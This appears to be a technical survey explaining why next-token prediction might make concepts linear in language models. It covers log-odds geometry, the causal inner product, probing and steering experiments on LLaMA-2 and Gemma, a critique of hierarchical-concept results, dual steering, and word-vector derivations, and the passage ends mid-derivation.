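# Why next-token prediction might make concepts linear: derivations, conditions and limits

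## How a model scores the next token, and what "linear" can mean

The linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims about language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. The simplest version is that a model represents a concept such as gender, verb tense or the language of a text as a direction in a vector space, so that changing the concept means moving along a line. A good deal of evidence supports some version of this. That is odd, because developers train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, and this task is not defined in terms of concepts or directions.

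Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, tried to derive the pattern from the training task, starting from the worry that the apparent linearity might be an illusion. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, asked why one kind of geometry should keep turning up when two models can have different internal vectors and still produce exactly the same predictions.

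### From text to probabilities

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. LLaMA-2, a Meta model used in several of the experiments, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Most large language models are transformers, the standard architecture according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). A transformer passes the text so far through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new vector, the hidden state. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) uses separate notation for the hidden states of inner layers and for the last layer's hidden state. The distinction matters because only the last layer's hidden state enters the formula for the next-token probabilities.

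That last vector, for a text x, is the context vector f(x); much of the literature calls it the embedding. The model also has a token vector g(y), or unembedding, for every token y in the vocabulary. Both kinds have the same number of entries, the model's width. A token's score is the dot product f(x)·g(y): multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. A rule named softmax then turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum over the whole vocabulary:

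p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

Training compares these probabilities with real text. At each position the penalty, or cross-entropy, is −log p(y | x), where y is the token that actually came next. Gradient descent lowers the average penalty by repeatedly making small changes to all the model's adjustable numbers. The penalty depends on the vectors only through the probabilities.

Now take two tokens, y₁ and y₀, and divide the probability of one by that of the other. The sum in the denominator is the same for both, so it cancels. Taking the logarithm gives the log-odds:

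log [p(y₁ | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₀))

The derivations all rely on this identity. Its left side describes predictions, which one could in principle check against word counts in text, and its right side describes geometry. The identity holds for every model of this form, trained or untrained, so it cannot by itself make any concept linear.

### A four-word example

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens and each vector has two entries. The context vector is (0.5, 2), which a model might produce after a sentence about a monarch who is more likely a woman than a man.

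| Token | Token vector | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.045 |
| woman | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.074 |
| king | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.333 |
| queen | (1, 1) | 2.5 | 0.548 |

The penalty is about 0.60 if the next token is "queen" and about 3.10 if it is "man". "Man" and "woman" form a counterfactual pair, meaning two tokens that differ in only one concept, and so do "king" and "queen". Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives (1, 0), and subtracting "king" from "queen" gives the same result. The log-odds of "woman" over "man" and of "queen" over "king" are therefore both 0.5. A different context vector could change this value, but it would still be the same for both pairs.

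Marconato and colleagues prove the link between parallel differences and this agreement across contexts in both directions. If one difference vector is a multiple of the other, their dot products with any context vector are related by that same multiple, and so are the two log-odds. Conversely, if the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are β times those of "woman" over "man" in every context, then the vector (queen − king) − β(woman − man) has a dot product of zero with every context vector. If the context vectors span the whole space, this vector must be zero, so the differences are parallel. If they do not span it, the differences may not be parallel, but the deviation never affects a score.

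The probabilities in a single context do not determine whether the differences between word vectors are parallel. If "queen" moves to (3, 0.5), its score in the context above is still 2.5, so all four probabilities stay the same. But "queen" minus "king" is now (3, −0.5), which is not parallel to (1, 0). The change affects probabilities in other contexts. With a context vector of (0.5, 0), the log-odds of "queen" over "king" become 1.5, while those of "woman" over "man" remain 0.5. The geometric puzzle therefore becomes the question of why a hint about gender should shift the log-odds of "queen" over "king" in fixed proportion to those of "woman" over "man" across all the texts a model might receive.

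Some of the geometry, however, doesn't affect the predictions. Suppose we multiply every token vector by the matrix A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and every context vector by the inverse transpose of A. The token vectors become (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1), and the context vector becomes (0.5, 1.5). The two changes cancel in each dot product, so the scores are still 0, 0.5, 2 and 2.5. The two gender differences are still equal to each other, and so are the two royalty differences ("king" minus "man", "queen" minus "woman"). But the royalty difference has changed from (0, 1) to (1, 1), so the angle between gender and royalty has changed from 90 degrees to 45.

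*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) points out that any invertible matrix would work, and that one can also add the same constant vector to every token vector. Neither change affects the training penalty. Parallel directions stay parallel, but the angles between directions can change. Calling two concepts orthogonal or similar therefore requires a rule for measuring angles, which the probabilities do not determine. One proposal is the causal inner product, which makes concepts orthogonal when each can vary freely without changing the other.

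### Three meanings of "linear"

So far, "linear" has meant that differences are parallel. Researchers also use the word for two other findings, and Veitch (2023) remarked in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* that the three have no obvious connection. Park and colleagues name them as follows.

- **Subspace:** the differences between all counterfactual pairs for a concept lie along one line.
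- **Measurement:** a linear probe, meaning a classifier that works from a weighted sum of a vector's entries, can recover the concept.
- **Intervention:** adding a fixed "steering vector" changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

All three hold in the four-word model. The first entry of the context vector is the gender log-odds, so a probe with weights (1, 0) recovers it exactly. Adding (1, 0) to the context vector raises the gender log-odds from 0.5 to 1.5 and leaves the log-odds of "king" over "man" at 2.

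After the change of matrix, though, measuring and steering need different vectors. The probe is still (1, 0). Adding it to the new context vector raises the gender log-odds to 1.5, as before, but also raises the log-odds of "king" over "man" from 2 to 3. The vector that shifts gender alone is now (1, −1). In the original version, one vector worked for both only because of how the axes happened to be arranged.

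In real models, the meanings of "linear" can also diverge because of correlations in the data. Park and colleagues note that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could absorb that correlation, whereas the difference between a French word and its English translation would not. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a successful probe does not establish that the model uses what the probe finds. They also describe a case in which the probes' accuracy depended on how the experimenters defined the concept. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for "black piece or white piece" reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for "my piece or your piece" reached 99 per cent.

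Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied both measurement and intervention in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, averaged the hidden states for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions to get a vector for each one. The model's preference for an activity correlated at 0.71 with how strongly the activity's description lined up with the "blissful" vector. Adding that vector raised the preference score (an Elo rating, as in chess) by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. These results are good evidence of linearity in the measurement and intervention senses. The study did not test whether counterfactual pairs have parallel differences, and it concerned inner layers, where the softmax formula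 does not directly apply.

The subspace sense has the most exact definition. Park and colleagues start from a binary concept, a property with two values that can change while other properties stay fixed. The cone of a vector v is the set of its positive multiples, αv with α > 0. A concept is linear in the token vectors if there is one vector v such that

g(y₁) − g(y₀) lies in the cone of v for every counterfactual pair (y₀, y₁).

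That v is the concept direction, and it is unique apart from its length. The definition uses a cone because a line would also allow differences that point in opposite directions. If "queen" minus "king" pointed opposite to "woman" minus "man", every hint that made "woman" more likely would make "queen" less likely. The definition doesn't fix the lengths of the differences, so one pair may respond to the same hint twice as strongly as another. Jiang and colleagues also apply the definition to context vectors, using pairs of contexts that differ in one concept.

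Real vectors meet this standard only roughly. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) measures how closely they meet it with the cosine similarity between two differences, which equals 1 when the cone condition holds. In the paper's image network, trained on pictures of coloured shapes, the cosine for shape moved up and down during training and levelled off well below 1.

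They also relate the cosine to a probe's error rate. If a probe for shape is trained only on red objects and tested on blue ones, its error rate under mild assumptions is about Φ(−αD/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, α the cosine, D the distance between the averages of the two blue shapes, and σ the spread of the blue objects' scores. At α = 0 the probe does no better than chance. Intermediate values need careful interpretation in a softmax model, because an invertible matrix that preserves every probability can change a cosine from 0.8 to 0.3, and only exact parallelism is always preserved.

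In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah proposes a looser definition of "linear". Under it, a representation is linear when features combine by addition and when scaling a feature up makes it more intense, whether or not each feature occupies a single direction.

### From word analogies to large models

The pattern is older than large language models. Researchers who studied word vectors from earlier neural networks had found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector closest to that of "queen". Mikolov and colleagues, in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), then designed new models to preserve such regularities and a larger set of analogies to measure them. Some analogies can be solved without using the relation they are meant to test. Linzen, in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016), included a baseline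 that ignores the first pair of words and returns the nearest neighbour of the third, which is likely to succeed when the difference within a pair is small. Scores also depended on the questions. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reached 75 per cent on earlier analogy tests and less than 30 per cent on a larger one, according to Lee and colleagues. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, in *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020), agreed that the standard test was flawed, but found with better measures that several popular sets of word vectors do encode regularities. The name "linear representation hypothesis" caught on after Elhage and colleagues used it in 2022; Lee and colleagues count two new papers with the phrase that year and 447 in 2025. Park and colleagues tested for the pattern in a large model, examining 27 concepts in the token vectors of LLaMA-2. For all but one, the relation between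 a thing and its part, the differences between counterfactual pairs lined up with a common direction much better than differences between random pairs did.

Researchers have offered several explanations for why next-token prediction should make concepts linear. One is that if the odds between a concept's two values in the text do not depend on the other concepts, a model that matches those odds must have parallel differences. Jiang and colleagues give a version of that argument and add a second, based on the implicit bias of gradient descent, which is its tendency to settle on one kind of solution among many that fit equally well. They argue that this bias favours parallel differences even where the text does not require them. A third explanation is that a model has far fewer dimensions than tokens, so it must compress the statistics of text, and the strongest patterns that survive compression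 may be the ones that appear as directions. Linearity might instead be a property of the predictions themselves, since models that predict identically have, under suitable conditions, the same vectors up to a linear map. Finally, a well-trained model may recover the latent variables, the unobserved quantities that generated the text, and its vectors may be linear in concepts because concepts are among those variables.

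## Concepts as word pairs, and the causal inner product

An explanation of why concepts become linear needs a definition of "concept" that does not already mention vectors. Park and colleagues define a concept through words, as an unobserved variable that depends on the text so far and helps to determine the next word. Changing only that variable turns one member of a counterfactual pair, such as "king" and "queen", into the other. The theory needs no other information about a concept than these pairs. They assume that the concept's value can be read from the word, so "king" always counts as male. They also put the two values in order, in this example from male to female.

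Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values corresponds to a word. Gender is separable from the choice between English and French, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because a word cannot be changed from English into both French and Russian at once.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, point out that one word pair can illustrate several concepts. "King" and "queen", for example, differ in gender, but also in their first letter and their rank in a pack of cards. Using many pairs reduces this problem, because "actor" and "actress" have only the gender difference in common with "king" and "queen". They also object that it is unclear which pairs of single tokens would define important concepts such as truthfulness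 and sycophancy, and this objection is harder to answer.

### Probes and steering vectors

If gender is linear in the token vectors, each pair's difference is αv, where v is the concept direction and α is a positive number, and the log-odds become

log [p(y₁ | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = α f(x)·v

This theorem connects word pairs to linear probes. If the next word is certain to be either "king" or "queen", the log-odds between them are a weighted sum of the entries of the context vector, and the weights come from v. The same weights work for "man" and "woman", up to the factor α.

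Defining a direction among context vectors takes more care, because a text doesn't have a gender in the way that "king" does. It only makes some values more likely than others. Park and colleagues consider pairs of texts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Let f₀ and f₁ be the two context vectors, W the target concept and Z any concept separable from it. The pair qualifies if

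- p(W = 1 | f₁) > p(W = 1 | f₀), so the second text makes a female word more likely;
- p(Z | W, f₁) = p(Z | W, f₀) for every such Z, so that, among words of a given gender, the balance between English and French is the same after both texts.

The concept is linear in the context vectors if f₁ − f₀ points in the same direction u for every qualifying pair. Park and colleagues prove that u·v > 0, and that u·v′ = 0 when v′ is the token-vector direction of a concept separable from W. If v and the directions of d − 1 such concepts form a basis of the space, where d is the model's width, then u is the only direction that meets these requirements.

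Adding cu to a context vector therefore steers gender. It changes the gender log-odds by αc(u·v), which is positive when c is positive. It doesn't affect the log-odds of "roi" over "king", because the change is proportional to u·v′, which is zero.

Both theorems assume that a concept is linear and derive the probe or the steering vector from that assumption. They would still be true for a model with no linear concepts, but they wouldn't apply to any of its concepts. They are useful here because they define precisely what an explanation of linearity has to explain.

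### Choosing a way to measure angles

Matched words are easy to collect, but it is hard to find texts that meet the second condition for every separable concept, so a rule for converting v into u would help. Park and colleagues get one by solving a different problem, which is that training does not determine angles. In the four-word example, changing the matrix turned a right angle into a 45-degree angle without altering any score.

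An inner product is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. It has the form ⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀMb, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length. The ordinary dot product uses M = I. Park and colleagues choose M so that ⟨v, v′⟩ is zero whenever v and v′ belong to causally separable concepts, and they call an inner product with this property a causal inner product.

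Such a rule also does the conversion. For a fixed v, taking the inner product with v is a function that assigns a number to each token vector. A context vector is a function of the same sort, because it assigns the score f·g to each token vector g. And since ⟨v, g⟩ = (Mv)·g, the function that belongs to v is simply the dot product with Mv. Mathematicians call this correspondence the Riesz isomorphism. The vector Mv meets both requirements for a steering direction:

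(Mv)·v = ⟨v, v⟩ > 0 and (Mv)·v′ = ⟨v, v′⟩ = 0

So, under the basis condition above, u = Mv up to length.

It is impractical to find M by estimating the directions of thousands of separable concepts and solving for a matrix that makes them orthogonal. Park and colleagues instead make an assumption about the vocabulary. If someone picks a token uniformly at random, learning that it is French should give little information about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Formally, u·g and u′·g are uncorrelated for separable concepts. The assumption applies to the list of tokens, not to running text, where French passages might well mention men more often.

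Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the token vectors. The assumption then becomes

0 = uᵀΣu′ = vᵀMΣMv′

Now take d mutually separable concepts, scale their directions so that ⟨v, v⟩ = 1, and make them the columns of a matrix G. Orthogonality means that GᵀMG = I, and therefore M⁻¹ = GGᵀ. Uncorrelatedness means that GᵀMΣMG is a diagonal matrix, which Park and colleagues write as D⁻¹. Because MG is the inverse transpose of G, this rearranges to Σ = GD⁻¹Gᵀ. If D is the identity matrix, Σ equals GGᵀ, which is M⁻¹, and so

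M = Σ⁻¹

Park and colleagues use this formula but acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing D, which contains d free numbers (4,096 in LLaMA-2). A different D would keep the d concepts orthogonal to one another but could change the angles between other directions.

In the four-word vocabulary, the token vectors after the change of matrix were (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1), with gender along (1, 0) and royalty along (1, 1). Their covariance is ¼[[2, 1], [1, 1]], so M = 4[[1, −1], [−1, 2]]. Under this inner product, gender and royalty are orthogonal again. Multiplying gender by M gives (4, −4), which points along (1, −1), the vector that shifted gender alone. The same happens for any other invertible matrix, because Σ changes together with the vectors.

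This works only if the vocabulary is balanced. Suppose the vocabulary also contains "prince", with the same vector as "king", but not "princess". (LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into two tokens.) The formula then puts gender and royalty about 80 degrees apart, although the two concepts are still just as separable.

### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. Their 27 concepts included verb endings, plurals, countries and capitals, capitalisation, four pairs of languages, and how common a word is ("bad", "terrible"). Only words that form a single token have a token vector, so the number of usable pairs ranged from 4 for pronouns and possessives to 63 for plurals. Some tokens were also ambiguous. For example, the token for the French word "est" also appears at the start of "estuary".

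To test a pair, they averaged the differences of all the concept's other pairs and projected the pair's own difference onto that average, using the causal inner product. Leaving the pair out matters because a difference always lines up to some extent with an average that contains it. For comparison, they projected the differences of 100,000 random word pairs. Only the relation between a thing and its part ("bus", "seats") failed the test. The relation between a thing and its colour ("ant", "black") passed, but its differences could line up merely because the second word is always a colour and colour words resemble one another.

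Under the causal inner product, most concept directions were nearly orthogonal. The exceptions largely made sense. The ten verb concepts overlapped with each other, as did the language pairs, and capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French-to-Spanish, perhaps because those two languages capitalise words in similar ways. Park and colleagues were surprised that the ordinary dot product also made most separable concepts nearly orthogonal in LLaMA-2, a pattern that Jiang and colleagues try to derive from a model of text. But the ordinary dot product did worse in detail, showing overlap between word frequency and many unrelated concepts and missing the overlap between English-to-French and French-to-German. In Gemma-2B, a small Google model, it did not capture the relations between concepts, while the causal inner product still did.

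Park and colleagues also checked their assumption about the vocabulary and found that u·g and u′·g were uncorrelated for a pair of separable concepts. With M = Σ⁻¹, the covariance uᵀΣu′ equals vᵀΣ⁻¹v′, which is the inner product of the two concepts. The check therefore measures the same quantity as the orthogonality result and is not independent evidence.

The probing and steering tests are more informative because they use context vectors, which were not used to estimate v or M. The French-to-Spanish direction, computed from word pairs alone, separated 218 French contexts from 214 Spanish ones taken from Wikipedia, while the gender direction did not separate them. For steering, Park and colleagues used 15 prompts after which the model's top prediction was "king", such as "Long live the". Adding a multiple of Σ⁻¹v for gender raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and left the log-odds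 of "King" over "king" roughly constant. With a large enough multiple, "queen" became the most likely next word after "Long live the", and "king" fell out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the same intervention made "woman" the most likely next word and "queen" the second most likely.

### Categories and hierarchies

Many concepts have no counterfactual pairs. For the concept of being an animal, no word pairs with "dog" the way "queen" pairs with "king". Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, therefore represent an attribute by the set of tokens that have it. "Dog" belongs to the sets for both mammals and animals, and mammal is subordinate to animal because the mammal set lies inside the animal set. The paper again aims to describe the structure of linear concepts where they exist,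 not to explain why they exist.

A steering vector for "animal" must still make animal words more likely without affecting separable concepts, but now it must also not affect subordinate concepts. If it made "bird" more likely relative to "mammal", it would represent a mixture of "animal" and "bird".

Under this requirement, adding the animal vector must leave the log-odds between "dog" and "cat" unchanged, because the contrast between them is itself subordinate to "animal". That is possible only if both token vectors have the same dot product with the animal vector. By the same argument, all animal words share one dot product and all other words share a lower one, which a suitable choice of origin makes zero. Park and colleagues do not expect training to produce such a vector exactly, and predict only that the dot products for the two groups will cluster around two well-separated values.

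The gap between the values gives each feature a natural length as well as a direction, so features can be added and subtracted. If ℓ(x) is the vector for feature x, the contrast between mammals and birds is ℓ(bird) − ℓ(mammal). Park and colleagues represent a category such as {mammal, bird, fish} by the polytope with these vectors as its corners. If the model can give the options any combination of probabilities, the polytope is a simplex, which is a triangle for three options and a tetrahedron for four. Three vectors on one line would not be enough, because moving along the line to make "fish" more likely would also change the odds between "mammal" and "bird".

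The main theorem concerns levels of a hierarchy. In the case of animals and mammals,

ℓ(animal) ⊥ ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)

The difference on the right separates mammals from other animals, a distinction subordinate to "animal". Adding ℓ(animal) must not affect that distinction, so the two vectors are orthogonal under the causal inner product. Therefore ℓ(animal) is also orthogonal to ℓ(bird) − ℓ(mammal), and successive steps down a hierarchy are orthogonal to each other. The vector for "dog" is the vector for "animal" plus an orthogonal step to "mammal" and another orthogonal step to "dog".

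Park and colleagues tested this with WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind. They used 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories, each with at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary. For each category they fitted a vector to 70 per cent of the words, choosing a direction along which the category's words lay close together and far from the rest. They scaled each vector so that words in the category should score 1 and other words 0. The held-out 30 per cent scored close to 1 on average, and random words scored close to 0. When they shuffled the token vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0. LLaMA-3-8B gave similar results.

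In a steering test, adding the plant-to-animal vector raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, and changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. The reptile-mammal changes varied considerably, though, with a standard deviation of 1.22. A shift of that size changes the odds between two words by a factor of more than three.

The method covers only the last layer and single-token words. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a different method for entities whose names need several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", and tracks their representations through the inner layers.

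### Whether whitening creates the geometry

All of these angles depend on the causal inner product. Using it amounts to whitening the token vectors (transforming them so that their covariance is the identity matrix) and then taking ordinary dot products. When Park and colleagues left out the whitening in Gemma-2B, the orthogonality between levels disappeared. Golechha and colleagues argue that whitening alone produces the result.

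Their argument is simplest for a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens. Whitening can then make all token vectors orthogonal, and any hierarchy, however silly, has the predicted geometry. They take the first six letters of the alphabet and declare a, b and c to be "bleggs", with a as a special kind of blegg called a "lant". If the vector for a category is the average of its members' vectors, then ℓ(blegg) has a dot product of 1/3 both with ℓ(lant) and with itself, so it is orthogonal to ℓ(lant) − ℓ(blegg). (Golechha and colleagues use sums instead of averages, for which this particular relation fails, but averages repair the example.)

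Real models have fewer dimensions than tokens, so the vectors cannot all be exactly orthogonal. But the cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, which is about 0.02 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, so we would expect even unrelated vectors to be nearly orthogonal. Simplices are unremarkable too, because a few random points in a high-dimensional space almost always form one.

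Golechha and colleagues reran the original code on groups of words that should not have had the predicted structure. One group contained emotions, where they expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions. Another contained five meaningless categories, with members such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". They also replaced the model's token vectors with random ones. In each case they found much the same geometry as for animals. A commenter on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique, repeated the test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary. These also formed simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those for animals.

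Kiho Park replied that the plot of joy and sadness did not use an estimate of the vector for joy. When he computed one from the critics' own word lists, its cosine with the vector for sadness was 0.22, about ten times the typical value for random vectors. The theory predicts a positive cosine here because the two categories share the parent "emotion". But he agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the revised paper added several.

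In one of them, the researchers replaced each category's parent with a random category. The cosine between the parent and the step from parent to child was then far from zero. This rules out the simplest form of the objection, that high dimension alone produces the predicted right angle. If two vectors are unrelated and equally long, the cosine between the first and the step from the first to the second is about −0.7.

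However, the orthogonality remained when the token vectors were shuffled. Park and colleagues explain why. Suppose a parent category has N words with random, mutually orthogonal vectors of squared length d, and a child category consists of some of those words. The parent's average vector has a dot product of d/N with both the child's average and itself, so it is orthogonal to the difference between the two averages. The critics were therefore right that overlap between the word lists is enough to produce the orthogonality, whatever the words mean.

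The researchers then estimated each category from its own random 70 per cent of the words, so that the child's list no longer lay inside the parent's. The cosines stayed close to zero with the real token vectors but fell to around −0.2 with shuffled ones. The simple calculation with averages predicts roughly this for meaningless categories, giving −0.24 when the child makes up half of the parent. The orthogonality that remains with the real vectors is therefore evidence that words in a real category share something that carries over from one sample to another. The scores of the held-out words support this more directly.

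The polytopes have weaker support. Park argues that the theory predicts more than a shape, since the words of each category should gather at its corner, but he concedes that in practice they are somewhat dispersed. The evidence from the 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 also calls for caution, because whitening would make most unrelated directions nearly orthogonal anyway. The overlaps between related concepts are therefore more informative than the many values near zero. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) accepts that the hierarchical geometry is real and robust, but derives it from how often words appear near one another, without exactly orthogonal concept directions.

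### Steering in the right coordinates

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, make a different criticism of their group's earlier steering tests, which measured log-odds between chosen words. The log-odds of "King" over "king" can stay constant while both words lose most of their probability to a third word.

Their revised theory begins with distance. Two context vectors should count as close if they lead to similar predictions, and the standard measure of the difference between predictions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average of log(p/q) over tokens drawn from p, and it is zero only when the predictions p and q are identical. For softmax it has a simple form. Let S(f) be the logarithm of the softmax denominator, so that log p(y | f) = f·g(y) − S(f). Then

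KL(f₀ ‖ f₁) = S(f₁) − S(f₀) − φ(f₀)·(f₁ − f₀)

Here φ(f₀) is the gradient of S at f₀. It is also the expected token vector (the average of all token vectors, weighted by their probabilities). The right-hand side is a Bregman divergence, the gap at f₁ between the convex function S and its tangent at f₀. The resulting geometry is "dually flat", meaning that it has two sets of coordinates, f and φ, each with its own straight lines. A line that is straight in one is generally curved in the other.

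In the original four-word example, the context vector (0.5, 2) has dual coordinates (0.62, 0.88). These are the probabilities that the next word is female and that it is royal, respectively.

Park and colleagues compared the two kinds of line in MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions to images and also uses softmax. Halfway along the ordinary line from "a black dog" to "a white dog", the model favoured pictures of a black-and-white dog, which suit both captions. Halfway along the dual line, it gave weight to pictures that suited either caption.

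This distinction exposes a problem with a common way of steering, which is to train a linear probe β and add it to the context vector. A probe assigns a number β·f to each context vector, just as a token vector does. It is therefore the same kind of object as a token vector, or as φ, and adding it to f mixes two kinds of object. Park and colleagues propose adding it to φ instead:

φ(f_new) = φ(f₀) + tβ

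They call this dual steering. In the altered four-word model, adding the gender probe (1, 0) to the context vector also made royalty more likely. Adding 0.1 times the probe to φ instead raises the probability of a female word from 0.62 to 0.72 and leaves the probability of a royal word at 0.88.

For a small step ε, the change in the context vector solves Cov[g | f] Δf = εβ, where the covariance weights tokens by their current probabilities. The earlier formula u = Σ⁻¹v has the same form but weights all tokens equally. Dual steering thus makes the conversion between the two kinds of vector depend on the context instead of keeping it fixed.

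The theorem behind the method assumes an exact probe, meaning that p(W = 1 | f) is a logistic function of β·f for every f. Suppose β·f must equal a chosen target c. If one of the context vectors f that meet this condition minimises KL(f₀ ‖ f), the gradient there, φ(f) − φ(f₀), must be perpendicular to every direction in which β·f stays constant. The gradient must therefore be a multiple of β, which is the dual steering formula.

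A second assumption ensures that the change spares other concepts. It requires the probabilities to factorise. After "He is my", for instance, the probability of "father" must equal the probability of a male value times the probability of the "parent" meaning, while neutral words such as "friend" have a probability of their own. The divergence then splits into two parts:

KL(f₀ ‖ f) = m₀ · KL(gender) + KL(everything else)

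where m₀ is the total probability of the gendered pairs before steering. The first part is the same for every f with β·f = c, so minimising the total means disturbing everything else as little as possible. If the order of f₀ and f in the divergence were reversed, the weight would be the probability of the pairs after steering. The minimum could then shrink that weight by moving probability from "father" and "mother" to "friend".

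Factorisation is a stronger condition than the 2024 definition of a linear concept. Under factorisation, the log-odds of "mother" over "father" equal those of "aunt" over "uncle" in every context the theorem covers. Those contexts span the whole space, so the two difference vectors must be equal, whereas the 2024 definition only requires them to be parallel. Park and colleagues accept that real models may not satisfy the factorisation assumption, and note that the difference between the two steering methods does not depend on it.

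They compared dual steering with simple addition of the probe in Gemma-3-4B, on verb forms and English-to-French, and in MetaCLIP-2, on colours, shapes and objects in photographs. Both methods made the target concept almost certain, but dual steering kept more probability on the relevant pairs and changed the probabilities and ranking of other outputs less. One Gemma prompt ended with "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Steering towards third-person verbs by simple addition sent much of the probability to "to" partway through, while dual steering moved it from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". When they steered MetaCLIP-2 from cat to dog, simple addition temporarily ranked a picture of a cat with a dog first.

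Simple addition worked well in some cases, especially when the probe was the average difference between two groups of context vectors and the total probability of the pairs stayed roughly constant. Even then, it could reorder the other outputs. The experiments did not test the group's earlier conversion by Σ⁻¹, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from letting the conversion vary with the context.

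The assumption of an exact probe also failed in practice. At the same value of β·f, the target concept usually had a lower probability in contexts produced by dual steering than in natural contexts. The probes separated the two groups of natural contexts well but became less accurate as steering moved the vectors away from the natural ones.

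## The view that text statistics make concepts linear

The most direct explanation for linear concepts is that they come from the statistics of the text. Suppose that whenever a passage triples the odds of "queen" over "king", it also triples the odds of "woman" over "man" and of "actress" over "actor". A model that fits the text must reproduce this pattern, and with a softmax output, it does so by making the differences between the output vectors in each pair parallel. On this view, the architecture and training algorithm don't matter as long as the model ends up with the right probabilities.

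### The criterion

Marconato and colleagues proved the exact condition behind the four-word example. Two token differences are parallel if and only if the log-odds of one pair of tokens are the same nonzero multiple of the other pair's log-odds in every text. This holds for any model that meets the diversity condition, which requires the context vectors to span the whole space and the differences between token vectors to span it too.

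This criterion uses the model's own probabilities, so explaining linearity by text statistics also requires assuming that real text has proportional log-odds and that the model fits real text closely. The criterion requires proportionality in every text, but exact proportionality fails in real text. After a list of chess pieces, for example, the odds of "queen" over "king" depend on which piece is missing, while the odds of "woman" over "man" do not. The explanation therefore requires proportionality to hold closely enough, in enough texts, to affect the vectors.

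### Derivations for word vectors

The argument is older than large language models. The designers of GloVe proposed that, for any word χ that might appear nearby,

p(χ | king) / p(χ | queen) ≈ p(χ | man) / p(χ | woman)

Both sides are about 1 for "food", above 1 for "he" and below 1 for "dress". By Bayes' rule, the left side is the factor by which seeing χ multiplies the odds of "king" over "queen". The condition therefore depends only on how χ changes the odds, whatever the initial odds were.

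This suits word vectors, because their dot products approximate the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of two words, log [p(w, χ) / p(w)p(χ)]. PMI adjusts for how common each word is. If the ratio condition holds exactly, the row for "king" minus the row for "queen" equals the row for "man" minus the row for "woman" in the full table of PMI values.

A next-token predictor has to match the odds themselves. Suppose "king" appears three times as often as "queen" in a text, but "man" only 1.5 times as often as "woman", and every context multiplies both odds by the same factor. The two log-odds then always differ by log 2 (about 0.69), so they are not proportional. A model can still fit them if one entry of its context vectors is always 1, because the token vectors can store the extra 0.69 in that entry. The king–queen and man–woman vector differences are then parallel except in that entry.

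Even for word vectors, the ratio condition is only approximate, and the vectors have a few hundred entries, while the PMI table has one column for every word in the vocabulary. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) addressed both problems in *RAND-WALK* with a model of how text is generated. A "discourse vector" c, representing the current topic, drifts slowly over a sphere in d dimensions. At each step, word w appears with probability proportional to exp(c·v_w), where v_w is the word's vector. This is the softmax formula with c as the context vector.

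They also assume that the word vectors spread evenly in all directions. The softmax denominator is then close to a constant Z for almost every c. (With vectors trained on Wikipedia, it mostly stayed within 10 per cent of its mean.) Neighbouring words share nearly the same c, and averaging over the sphere gives

log p(w, w′) ≈ |v_w + v_w′|² / 2d − 2 log Z

log p(w) ≈ |v_w|² / 2d − log Z

Subtracting the second expression, once for each word, from the first leaves PMI(w, w′) ≈ v_w·v_w′ / d.

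This approximation is rough. In the Wikipedia experiment its average error was 17 per cent, which is large compared with the gap between the right answer to an analogy and the runner-up. Arora and colleagues explain why analogies work anyway. If the ratio condition holds up to noise, every word χ in the vocabulary supplies one equation:

v_χ·(v_king − v_queen) = d log ν(χ) + noise

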